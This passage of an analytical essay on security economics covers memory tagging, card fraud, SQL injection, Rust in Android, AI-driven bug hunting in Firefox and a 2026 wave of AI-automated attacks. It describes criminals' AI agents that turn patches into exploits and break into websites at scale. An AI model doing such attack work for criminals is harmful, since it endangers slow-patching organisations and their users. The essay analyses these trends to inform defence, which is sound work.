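The survey concludes that protections that slow a program by more than about 10 per cent are rarely adopted, and that many also fail to work with older code. Defenders knew how to remove the cause but would not accept programs that took more than twice as long to run. Attackers beat the protections that people were willing to use, which may not have been the best available, so this history is weaker evidence for an endless race.

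Even a perfect check can interrupt the service it protects. In a shorter version of the survey, Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2014) add that an automatic defence shuts the program down when it detects an attack, whereas a programmer who fixes the flaw can let the program recover. An attacker who could no longer steal the clinic's records might still be able to take the portal offline by sending the long surname repeatedly.

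### Memory tagging on the iPhone

Hardware can greatly reduce the overhead of these checks. In 2019 the chip designer Arm published a scheme called memory tagging, in which the processor gives each block of memory a small secret tag and stores the same tag in pointers to the block. The program crashes if it uses a pointer whose tag doesn't match the block's. An overlong surname runs into a neighbouring block with a different tag. When the system reuses memory that the program has given up, that memory gets a new tag, so old pointers stop working.

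Arm's tags have only 16 possible values, so a stray pointer with a random tag would match about one time in 16. A failed guess crashes the program and leaves a record, which makes repeated guessing risky, so attackers would do better to learn the tag first. In 2024 Juhee Kim and colleagues did this on Google's Pixel 8 phone with an attack called TikTag. Like Spectre, it exploits the way processors execute instructions before knowing whether they are needed. It revealed tags more than 95 per cent of the time, in under four seconds.

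Apple introduced its own version in September 2025 with the iPhone 17. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a combination of stricter tagging, software that keeps different kinds of data in separate regions, and measures to keep the tags secret, including from attacks like TikTag. Apple's own attack team spent five years trying to break the design. It tried to rebuild six chains of exploits that spyware makers had used against iPhones, swapping in new flaws where the old ones no longer worked, but could not restore any of them. Apple says that a few flaws survive, such as an overflow that stays inside a single block, and that its aim was to make spyware much more expensive.

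The first public bypass came eight months later. Calif, a small security company, found two flaws in the core of macOS on a Mac with the M5 chip, which has the same protection. With help from Claude Mythos Preview, it had a working data-only exploit within a week. Calif says the model found the flaws quickly because they belonged to known classes, but that getting past the new protection still took human experts.

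That week probably understates the effort, because Calif had already been studying how to build exploits that survive memory tagging. The attack also started from an ordinary user account on the Mac, so it would not by itself give an attacker access to someone else's computer. *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) reports that Apple fixed the flaws in macOS 26.6.

In October, Calif demonstrated a jailbreak, which removes Apple's restrictions on a phone, on the new iPhone 18 Pro, according to WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026). It was the first since iOS 9 to survive a restart on current hardware. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reported that researchers had bypassed the memory protection and that Apple had responded with an update. In November, Calif posted a video of what it said was an exploit running on an iPhone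 in Lockdown Mode, Apple's strictest setting. Five days later, Calif had released no technical details and Apple had not responded, according to *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026).

The protection still seems to make attacks harder. ElcomSoft, which sells tools for extracting data from phones, says in *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* that its software works on older devices but fails on those with the new chips. Attackers can also avoid the protection by targeting people with out-of-date phones. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* describes a campaign, uncovered by the security firm Sekoia, that planted exploits on websites its targets were likely to visit and used only flaws that already had patches.

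### Card fraud after the chip

Payment card fraudsters responded to better protection mainly by moving to other targets. A magnetic stripe holds fixed data that anyone with a cheap reader can copy. A chip uses a secret key to compute a new code for each payment, so a recording of one payment is little use for making another. British banks introduced chip cards with PINs between 2003 and 2006.

Fraud in British shops fell from £219 million in 2004 to £98.5 million in 2008, according to APACS, then the trade body for UK payments. Over the same period, fraud on purchases made without the card present, mostly online or by phone, rose from £151 million to £328 million. Losses on British cards abroad rose from £92.5 million to £230 million, because the cards still had magnetic stripes and criminals could use copies in countries without chip readers. Total losses grew from £505 million to £610 million.

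Some of the increase in fraud without the card present would have happened without chips, because people were also shopping online far more. APACS estimated that online spending rose nearly twelvefold, from £3.5 billion in 2000 to £41.2 billion in 2008, while this type of fraud grew about four and a half times.

The United States offers a clearer comparison because much of the change came at once, after the card networks shifted the cost of some fraud onto shops without chip readers in October 2015. The Federal Reserve found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Remote fraud grew by 34 per cent while online retail sales grew by about 15 per cent, so a good part of the increase probably came from criminals switching from in-person to remote fraud.

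Yet British card fraud later fell relative to spending, from 12.4 pence per £100 in 2008 to 8.3 pence in 2016, although the total in pounds was about the same. By then, banks had added checks to online payments and more countries had adopted chip cards. Card fraud is far from over, but defenders had made progress in the economic sense of "solved".

### Keeping data apart from commands

Some defences have removed the cause of an attack altogether. One of the clearest examples is the defence against SQL injection, an attack on databases that the security researcher Jeff Forristal described publicly in 1998. When a receptionist searches for a patient, the portal sends the database a command written in a language called SQL. If a careless programmer has built that command by pasting the surname straight into its text, nothing marks where the surname ends. Somebody can then type a "surname" that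 contains a further command, and the database may carry it out and return every record it holds.

Many programmers first tried to filter out suspicious characters. Attackers found other ways to write the same commands, and the filters grew longer. A parameterised query blocks the attack however it is written. The program sends the database a command with a blank for the surname, and the database interprets the command before it receives the surname. If the surname contains commands, the database treats them as part of the name and finds no matching patient.

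An attacker can't get past a parameterized query with more money or cleverer input, provided the database keeps the query's commands separate from the values users enter. Some software that connects programs to databases only imitates this separation by inserting the values into the query text, and researchers have found flaws in that approach. Parameters usually can't stand in for table and column names either, so programmers who let users choose those names need another safeguard. Parameterized queries also do nothing about overly broad permissions.

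The larger problem is code that doesn't use the method. In 2023 a criminal group exploited an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and stole data from more than two thousand organisations. The following year the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI were still urging software makers to adopt parameterised queries, which had been available for decades. The non-profit MITRE ranked SQL injection third on its 2024 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. Attacks have therefore continued despite a complete technical solution. That solution also doesn't carry over directly to prompt injection, because an AI model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text.

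### Memory-safe languages

Memory-safe languages do something similar for memory corruption. Rust, the one Google has adopted most widely for the low-level parts of Android, does much of its checking before the program runs. Its compiler tracks which part of a program may use each piece of memory, and for how long, and rejects code that might use memory the program has given up. Where the compiler can't confirm that a position lies inside a list, it adds a check that happens while the program runs. Doing much of the checking in advance avoids most of the slowdown that made full memory safety impractical for C, but programmers have to write the code in Rust.

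Google decided to use Rust mainly for new Android code and leave most of the old code alone. Its engineer Jeff Vander Stoep reported in *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) that memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, or from 76 to 35 per cent of the total. By 2024 there were fewer than 50, making up 24 per cent. In *Rust in Android* (2025), he reported that the share had fallen below 20 per cent for the first time.

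The numbers fell quickly even though millions of lines of C and C++ remained. Google says this is because most memory flaws are in new or recently changed code, since people gradually find and fix the ones in older code. The company estimated in 2024 that five-year-old code had 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Writing new code in a memory-safe language therefore prevents most memory flaws.

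Vander Stoep also compared the rate of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Rust with the rate in C and C++. Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust had one known vulnerability of this kind, which engineers caught before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million for C and C++. A rate based on a single case could easily be off by several times, and researchers have had longer to search the older code, but neither problem comes close to explaining a five-thousandfold difference.

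Vulnerabilities other than memory errors seem to have become more numerous, judging by Google's own figures. In 2019, 223 memory errors made up 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities, which leaves about 70 of other kinds. The same calculation for 2022 gives nearly 160. Researchers may have turned to other flaws as memory errors became scarcer, or Android may have had more code to examine. The change was probably still an improvement, because in 2022 memory errors made up about a third of Android's vulnerabilities but 86 per cent of the critical ones.

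Programs written in memory-safe languages can still rely on code that those languages don't fully protect. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where programmers take on some responsibility for memory so that they can control hardware or work with older code. Java is memory-safe too, but Szekeres and colleagues mention that hackers at a 2013 contest exploited memory bugs in Oracle's Java software, much of which is written in C and C++. Attackers can also still search all the old code for bugs, though Mozilla hopes that defenders can search it more thoroughly.

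### Raising the cost or removing the cause

These cases support a distinction between defences that make an attack harder and defences that remove the flaw it exploits. Random addresses make an attack harder because the attacker also needs a leak that reveals them. How much protection they give depends on how hard such leaks are to find, which can change even if the defence stays the same. Apple designed its memory protection before AI models could find flaws in operating systems within days. A parameterised query doesn't weaken in this way, because a sound query leaves no SQL injection flaw for better tools to find.

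Whether a defence removes the cause of an attack or only makes the attack harder depends on how broadly we define the attack. Chips removed the main cause of counterfeit cards, at least where shops stopped accepting the magnetic stripe. But they only made card fraud in general harder, because thieves could still type a stolen number into a website.

This history may be biased, because people write about defences that fail dramatically and forget those that work. Nobody reports an attack that didn't happen. The 2013 survey includes its six exploits because they succeeded, and nobody knows how many attackers gave up. Szekeres and colleagues recall that "pundits have proclaimed that the problem had finally been solved" only for later attacks to prove them wrong, but defences that didn't solve the whole problem may still have had lasting success against part of it.

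In the 1960s, American phone companies sent control signals down the same lines as callers' voices, and people who could imitate a 2,600-hertz control tone made long-distance calls for free. From the 1970s, the companies moved the signals to a separate channel, and the trick stopped working. Few people now remember it as a security problem. The new channel accepted commands from anyone connected to it, and in 2017 thieves used this weakness to intercept text messages and empty German bank accounts, but the original attack has not returned.

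A better test is to count all the flaws a company fixes, famous or not. Matt Miller, a security engineer at Microsoft, presented such a count in a 2019 talk. Twelve years of mitigations and bug-hunting had almost eliminated flaws like the overlong surname, once among the most common, from Microsoft's products. Yet memory errors of all kinds still made up about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities it patched each year, as they had since 2006. In Android, their share fell by more than two thirds in six years once Google changed the programming language. The companies differ in other ways, and both were reporting on their own products. But the sceptic's bias can't explain the contrast, because neither count depends on which attacks became famous.

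## Can the flaws in a program be used up?

Google's and Microsoft's counts show which kinds of flaw are becoming rarer, but not how many flaws remain. In April 2026 Mozilla argued that the flaws in its Firefox browser are finite and that AI now lets defenders find them all.

### What the models found in Firefox

Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 first scanned Firefox's code in February. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, it scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and produced 112 reports. These included 22 security flaws, 14 of them high-severity, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed another 271 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found.

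Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how engineers point the model at one file, tell it that the file contains a bug, and ask it to build a test that triggers the bug. Running the test shows whether the flaw is real. Earlier models had overwhelmed developers with plausible reports of flaws that didn't exist. Some of the real flaws found with the new method were 15 or 20 years old.

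Mozilla fixed a total of 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Besides the 271, these included 41 that outsiders reported and 111 that Mozilla's own staff found. The staff found about a third of the 111 with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older techniques such as fuzzing. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating doesn't prove that a flaw can be used to take over a computer, because Mozilla usually bases it on the way the program crashes and doesn't try to build an exploit. Most attacks would also need more than one flaw because of the sandbox. The logs showed the model repeatedly trying a kind of sandbox escape that researchers had used in earlier years. Every attempt failed because Mozilla had changed the design to block that whole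 approach instead of fixing each case separately.

### Why cheap discovery could help the defender

Fuzzing takes little effort, so defenders do a lot of it and fix what it finds. The remaining flaws tend to be those that only a skilled person reading the code would notice. An attacker can spend months looking for one of these, but a defender doesn't have the resources to search that long for every one. Mozilla argues that this gap gave attackers their advantage, and that it closes once a machine can find any flaw an expert can.

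Attackers can use the same machines, but Anderson's example of a product with a million bugs shows why the defender may still gain more. Suppose AI makes everyone's testing 1,000 times faster. The lone attacker, who used to find one bug a year, could now find about 1,000. But the defender, with 10,000 times as many hours, would miss only about 45 of the million (1,000,000 × e⁻¹⁰). If the defender searches first and everyone installs the fixes, the attacker would have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding any of those 45 in a year. This result depends on the defender's advantage in resources, which a small company selling software to clinics wouldn't have. The example also assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find.

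In support, Mozilla reports that it has found no category of flaw that people can find but Mythos Preview can't, and that an elite researcher could have found every flaw it has seen from the model. Mozilla expects that future models won't find new kinds of flaw that people can't understand, because engineers designed Firefox in modules that people can reason about.

The second observation is weaker than it sounds. Understanding a flaw from a working test is much easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, and experts had missed some of these flaws for two decades. A better model might find many more flaws of familiar kinds.

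In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) agreed with Mozilla, but wrote that the technology favours defenders only if they can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly. Browser makers are unusually good at this. Mozilla moved Firefox to a faster release cycle in September, and it keeps the details of fixed flaws private until most users have the update. A clinic that updates its portal twice a year would benefit much less from the same discoveries.

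### A model of the stock

Finding every flaw that exists today wouldn't end the search if programmers kept adding new ones. Whelan (2004), in a message to a security mailing list, compared the work to bailing out a leaking ship. The bailing may be keeping the ship afloat even if the water level stays the same.

Suppose, as a simple illustration, that each month L new flaws enter a product and defenders find and fix a share d of the existing ones. The number of flaws stops changing when it reaches L/d, because the number fixed each month then equals the number added.

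| New flaws a month (L) | Share fixed each month (d) | Stock once it settles | Fixes a month once it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 1,000 | 20 |
| 20 | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| 100 | 20% | 500 | 100 |

Raising d from 2 to 20 per cent cuts the stock from 1,000 to 100. If L then rises fivefold, the stock grows to 500. Even if defenders fixed every existing flaw at the start of each month, the 20 new flaws added during the month would remain at the end of it. To have none, they would need to catch every flaw before release.

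The last column shows why fix counts are hard to interpret. In each of the first two rows, defenders fix 20 flaws a month, although one product has ten times as many flaws as the other. The count differs from 20 only while the number of flaws in the product is changing. If d jumps from 2 to 20 per cent, defenders fix 200 flaws in the first month, 67 in the seventh, and eventually 20 again.

The model also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose that one in every 20 new flaws is so obscure that defenders have only a 1 per cent chance of finding it each month. The number of obscure flaws would settle at 100, about as many as all the others combined (19 ÷ 0.2 = 95). An attacker with the same tools would struggle to find them too, but one with better tools might not. Finding every flaw therefore depends mostly on finding the hardest ones, and we can learn little about those from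 finding many easier ones.

### Did the count fall?

If Mozilla had found most of Firefox's flaws in April, the number of fixes should have dropped by the autumn. This is hard to check because Mozilla changed how it counts flaws. It used to publish flaws found by its own staff in bundles, with one identifier for each bundle. The advisory for Firefox 150 had 41 entries, but three of them were bundles containing a total of 316 flaws, so the release fixed about 354. In June, Mozilla (2026) listed 40 entries for Firefox 152, again including three bundles, but didn't say how many flaws the bundles contained.

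Braun and Kerschbaumer (*Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026) explain that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety flaw its staff find. This makes recent releases easier to compare with the full total for Firefox 150. Arghire (*Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, 2026) reported 167 security fixes in Firefox 159, released on 27 October.

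That is less than half of April's figure, but Firefox 159 came two weeks after the previous version and Firefox 150 came four weeks after its own, so the weekly rate hardly changed, from about 88 fixes in April to 84 in October. The proportion of serious flaws hardly changed either. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), a Japanese news report, put 108 of the 167 in the high category, or 65 per cent, compared with 66 per cent of the 271 in April. The comparison is rough, since it covers only two releases and leaves out smaller updates between them, but it shows no sign of the fall that the model would predict after a single jump in d.

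Yearly totals are even less useful. The tracking site stack.watch's *Mozilla Firefox Open source web browser* lists 189 Firefox vulnerabilities for all of 2025 and 929 for 2026 by mid-November, but some of that increase comes from the new way of counting.

The number may have stayed high for several reasons. The stock of flaws may be much larger than April's count suggested. Mozilla may also have kept extending its search. In May it was still scanning mainly selected parts of the code, and it said it had not yet found all the flaws. Or new flaws may be arriving faster. A better test would be to search the same old code every few months, with the same model and budget, and see whether each search finds fewer flaws.

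Few of these flaws seem to have harmed anyone. The site stack.watch lists the Firefox flaws that the US agency CISA has marked as exploited, and the newest entry dates from October 2024. Some attacks surely go undetected, but a browser can evidently contain hundreds of flaws while known attacks remain rare. Firefox may have been doing quite well by the economic meaning of "solved" before the AI search began.

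### Earlier attempts to measure depletion

Long before AI could find flaws, researchers were arguing about whether a program could run out of them. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla tested whether fixing flaws leaves noticeably fewer to find. If so, people should have found fewer flaws in a product as it aged. He used a US government database to follow four products: Windows NT 4.0 (111 known vulnerabilities), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). He found no clear decline in any of them.

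Rescorla then grouped flaws by the year in which they first appeared in a product. Only those from 1999 showed a clear decline in the rate of discovery. He concluded only that his data couldn't rule out a constant rate, not that the stock of flaws never shrinks.

Whelan's message about the ship was a reply to this paper. It makes a fair point about a product that keeps changing, but Rescorla had tried to avoid the problem by studying single releases, which gain no new flaws except through faulty patches. A more serious weakness was that the database often failed to record that a flaw also existed in older versions.

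*Milk or Wine*, a 2006 study by Ozment and Schechter, had better data. It examined OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. Ozment and Schechter searched the history of its source code to find when each of 140 vulnerabilities had entered it. Eighty-seven were already there when the study period began in May 1998. Of these, 58 were reported in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline.

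People took at least 2.6 years to report half of the old flaws, even counting only those that they eventually found. After seven and a half years, they had found an estimated 67.6 per cent of all the old flaws. That estimate is fragile, because only one of seven statistical models fitted the data well enough to use. Ozment later added a note to an earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, saying that depletion had started later and gone more slowly than he first calculated.

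Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the work to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 onwards. In both products, the number of known flaws per line of code generally fell over time. New code didn't become reliably safer, so the improvement came largely from finding and fixing flaws in existing code. This supports Mozilla's belief that defenders can reduce the number of flaws already in a program, but it doesn't show that fewer new ones are being added.

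None of these studies could measure how hard people were looking. Discoveries may fall because few flaws remain, or because researchers have lost interest in an old product. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 Mozilla vulnerability reports and found that the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. The AI search of 2026 suddenly increased search effort and exposed old flaws that earlier studies could not have counted. Estimates of how many flaws remain are therefore best read as estimates of what people could find with the methods of the time.

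### When two people find the same flaw

Fixing a flaw helps most if an attacker would otherwise have found it. Rescorla pointed out that publishing a patch also does harm, because it tells attackers about the flaw while many machines are still unpatched. Let p be the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw independently. Let C_private be the cost of the attacks made in secret before the flaw became public, and C_public the cost of the attacks that follow publication. In his model, disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

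p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public.

If p is 10 per cent, the secret attacks would have to cost more than nine times as much as the public ones, but at 50 per cent they would only have to cost more than the public ones.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) gave a rare estimate of how often such overlaps happen. The RAND researchers Ablon and Bogart obtained more than 200 vulnerabilities, with exploits, from a group that had collected them between 2002 and 2016. About 40 per cent were still unknown to the public. The flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years from private discovery to public disclosure, though SiliconANGLE (2017) reported that a quarter lasted less than about 18 months and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws.

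With a p of 5.7 per cent, secret attacks would have to do more than 16 times as much damage as public ones to justify disclosure. But 5.7 per cent is the overlap for only one year, and a flaw may stay in use for many. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also warns that the sample was small and perhaps unusual, and that the study measured how often flaws became public. It would therefore miss cases where an intelligence agency found the same flaw and kept it secret. A practitioner quoted in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* thought that such flaws typically lasted closer to one year.

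AI could make the overlap much larger. If attackers and defenders run similar models on the same code, they should often find the same flaws. An attacker's collection of secret flaws would then lose value faster, and each fix would be more likely to remove a flaw that attackers had found or would soon find. The low overlap in RAND's data comes from a time when finding flaws depended on scarce experts with different habits and interests, so it is a poor guide to the effect of Mozilla's search.

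### Code written by AI

AI also writes software, so it affects the other side of the model. Mozilla acknowledges in a footnote that AI could make programs too complex for people to understand, so that bugs become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

There is evidence that AI models write insecure code, but not enough to estimate L. In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, 89 programming tasks, and about 40 per cent of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. In 2025 the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 tasks and found flaws in 45 per cent of the results. Both studies deliberately used tasks in which a known kind of flaw was easy to introduce, and neither gave the same tasks to human programmers. The models were also older than the ones that searched Firefox in 2026.

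Changing more code doesn't necessarily introduce proportionally more flaws. One OpenBSD release in Ozment and Schechter's study changed about 420,000 lines and introduced 14 flaws that people later found, while another changed 2.2 million lines and introduced four. Across the eight releases old enough to compare, they found no significant correlation between how much code changed and how many flaws it introduced, though with so few releases they could easily have missed a real one.

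The model's fivefold rise in L is therefore only an assumption. But AI-written code could also lower d if it became so tangled that both people and models had trouble checking it. If d fell from 20 to 10 per cent, with 100 new flaws a month, the stock would return to 1,000, its level before the AI search began.

Mozilla plans to have its models examine every change to Firefox as programmers submit it, which would lower L. If this caught nine in ten of those 100 new flaws before release, the stock would settle at 100 even with the lower d. But the flaws that got through would probably be the hardest to find, so d might fall further.

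## Does AI favour the attacker or the defender?

When a supplier fixes a flaw, its customers stay vulnerable until they install the fix. AI has made it much faster to find flaws, but many organisations install patches as slowly as before, and attackers can study a patch in the meantime. AI may therefore help software suppliers while harming some of their customers.

### How a patch helps attackers

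The n-day problem arises in six steps:

1. Somebody finds a flaw and tells the supplier privately.
2. The supplier writes a patch and publishes it. Attackers can download it as easily as customers can.
3. Attackers compare the patched program with the previous version. The parts that changed show roughly where the flaw was.
4. They work out how to use the flaw and build an exploit.
5. They look for machines that still run the old version.
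6. Each customer tests the patch and installs it, and the exploit stops working on that customer's machines.

Customers are in danger if attackers reach step 5 before customers finish step 6. A supplier can keep its description of the flaw secret, but the patch reveals much about the flaw. Steps 3 and 4 used to take skilled people days or weeks, and AI can now do much of that work.

Faster exploits make the biggest difference to organisations whose patching used to be good enough. If attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, a browser that updates itself within a day is safe, and so is a company that installs every patch within 14 days. A clinic that takes 91 days is open to attack for 61 of them. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the browser is still safe and the clinic's exposure grows by about half, to 90 days, but the company goes from no exposure to 13 days.

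### What Google counted in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) gives the best figures so far. New vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in those eight months (about 18 a month), compared with 127 in all of 2025 (about 11 a month).

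Google attributes the rise mainly to attackers' fast use of known flaws (n-days) rather than to new zero-days. Markovic (2026) reported in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that zero-days also rose, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. If these averages cover the same flaws as the totals, exploited n-days rose from roughly 3 a month to 7, accounting for a little more than half of the total increase.

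The number of zero-days may have started to rise in August. A later article, Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), reports 22 in that month alone. The eight-month average was 11, so the other seven months must have averaged about nine, barely more than in 2025. A single month could be chance, but if the autumn months were similar, zero-days now matter more than the September study suggested.

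Google Threat Intelligence Group concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. It suggests, more tentatively, that attackers use so many n-days because they may find it easier or more efficient to use AI on patches and published flaws than to look for zero-days. We can't tell from the totals alone how much of the rise is due to AI, because disclosures were already growing quickly before the current models. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, cites US government figures showing that yearly submissions to the national vulnerability database rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. He also reports that many of this year's disclosures concern a handful of suppliers, including Oracle and the router brand Totolink.

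Disclosures can double without software becoming twice as dangerous. Suppliers usually publish a flaw along with its patch, so more disclosures may mean more repairs. Google saw attackers use only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed this year, though it can't count attacks that nobody noticed. The figures also leave out some repairs, because cloud companies often fix flaws on their own servers without a public record. Each exploited flaw counts only once, however many organisations attackers used it against.

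### The BeyondTrust flaw

BeyondTrust sells software that lets support staff control other people's computers remotely. Early in 2026, an AI research agent from Hacktron AI found, on its own, a flaw that let outsiders run commands on BeyondTrust's system without logging in. Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more by the seventh day. Between them, the groups gained greater privileges, stole data and installed malware, including cryptocurrency miners.

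An AI agent working for the defenders had found the flaw, and attackers benefited because they moved faster than some customers. We don't know whether those customers would have been better off if the agent had never looked. By Rescorla's reasoning, that depends on how likely attackers were to find the flaw themselves and how much damage they would have done with it in secret.

The flaws that AI finds seem more likely than others to be serious. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26 per cent of the rest. Google says this is largely because researchers often point their agents at infrastructure and at the boundaries between ordinary and privileged users. Attackers also favour those targets, so a customer who is slow to patch may be at greater risk from a flaw that AI found.

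### Attacks without a human operator

In May, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. The criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that mistakes in their implementation probably interfered with that plan.

By late summer, attackers were using AI more effectively. In late August they combined two zero-days in PaperCut, a program that manages printers. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that security researchers using language models had working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably used AI-built exploits hit hundreds of organisations. In one of them, the intruders gained administrator's control of the network within minutes of getting in. That leaves very little time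 for the kind of detection that Hutchins and colleagues rely on.

Until September, Google had not seen a fully automated attack system used against real targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes one called exploit_agent, which turned up on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, looks for the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it, which automates steps 3 and 4 of the n-day problem. The server also held data stolen from victims, so this was not just an experiment.

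Defenders still have some advantages against such systems. Google found that the automated tools attackers now use give up stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch, though it expects the tools to become stealthier. Many AI-written exploits also don't work, but defenders still have to spend time checking each one.

Automation also makes attacks cheap. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that from 25 September a single hacker's AI agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at about 100, or 8 per cent. The models cost about $5,000 to run, or $50 for each successful break-in, excluding the hacker's own time. Many small organisations were secure in the economic sense only because nobody would spend days of skilled work on attacking them, and at $50 a break-in they may no longer be.

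### Black October

People in the security industry call October 2026 "Black October". The best-documented event concerned PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. Researchers using AI models had found two flaws in it that were about ten years old. On 21 October the US agency CISA said it had not yet seen anyone exploit them. *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) reports that five days later CISA added them to its list of exploited flaws and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix their systems. Some European governments took websites offline instead. Taking a site offline prevents exploitation immediately, but it sacrifices availability to protect confidentiality and integrity.

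Reuters then surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms about the whole month. Most reported sharp increases in breaches, many between 30 and 100 per cent, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). The consultancy Kroll reported 72 per cent more incidents than in the previous October, and Cisco reported more than double its average for 2026. The Israeli company Sygnia said it turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. An American firm that tried to pay a ransom had to wait because the criminals were too busy.

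The survey is good evidence that many incident responders had far more work than usual, but weaker evidence of how much attacks increased overall. The firms used different baselines, and some counted requests for help instead of confirmed breaches. The cloud security company Wiz, for example, reported three times as many requests to investigate suspected breaches, and the alarm about PHP could have prompted some of them. Two large firms, Sophos and Huntress, saw no increase in incidents compared with the previous October. Rapid7's total rose by 41 per cent, but the number of severe incidents it handled stayed level.

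These counts also can't separate AI's contribution from other causes. The article's account of the month includes the theft of $6 billion by hackers from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October, but doesn't explain what part AI played. The increase in minor break-ins at Rapid7 is consistent with cheap automated attacks. If such attacks are the main change, October was worst for organisations with weak defences, and well-defended ones may have noticed little.

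### Why the advantage might change sides

The National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term because it speeds up attackers' work more than defenders'. Attackers can have AI research a target, search for flaws and write deceptive messages, and they lose little if an attempt fails. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate teams and install patches without breaking anything. These tasks are harder to speed up because they involve several groups of people and a mistake can stop a hospital or a payroll system from working.

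The National Academies think AI could give defenders the advantage in the longer term through better testing, safer system designs and layers of defence that AI operates continuously, but only if investment and coordination are sustained. They compare the present to the years around 2000, when companies connected computers to the internet much faster than they learned to secure them. Security improved after serious incidents led to better programming practices, reporting rules and cyber insurance. The Academies describe the task of the "next several years" as speeding up a similar transition.

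*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, a 2025 paper that combined benchmark results, a literature review and a survey of experts, also concluded that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026), Francis deSouza of Google Cloud predicted that code would eventually be harder to exploit than ever, but only after a "critical window of risk." Google sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in people believing both parts of that prediction.

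Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe gave a more general reason to expect this order of events in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). In their simple model of software attacks, when attackers and defenders both invest more, the attacker gains the advantage if both started from a low level, and the defender gains it if both started from a high one. They found the same pattern in a model of land invasions.

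Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and defender each have the same chance, p, of finding any one of them, independently of each other. The attacker needs to find at least one flaw that the defender has missed. When p is low, the defender misses nearly all the flaws, so an attacker who searches harder usually gains something. When p is high, the attacker finds many flaws, but the defender has already fixed almost all of them.

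This assumes that every customer installs each fix immediately. The last column of the table is for a customer who never installs any. Against that customer, the attacker can use any flaw that either side has found, because the defender's patches reveal the flaws they fix.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (p) | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw if the customer patches at once | The same chance if the customer never patches |
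|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 18% |
| 10% | 61% | 88% |
| 50% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 61% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 9% | almost 100% |

The second column is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰ and the third is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰. The risk rises and then falls for the customer who patches at once, as Garfinkel and Dafoe predict, but it only rises for the customer who never patches. More searching by defenders adds to the second customer's risk, so the fall that Garfinkel and Dafoe predict depends on customers installing the fixes.

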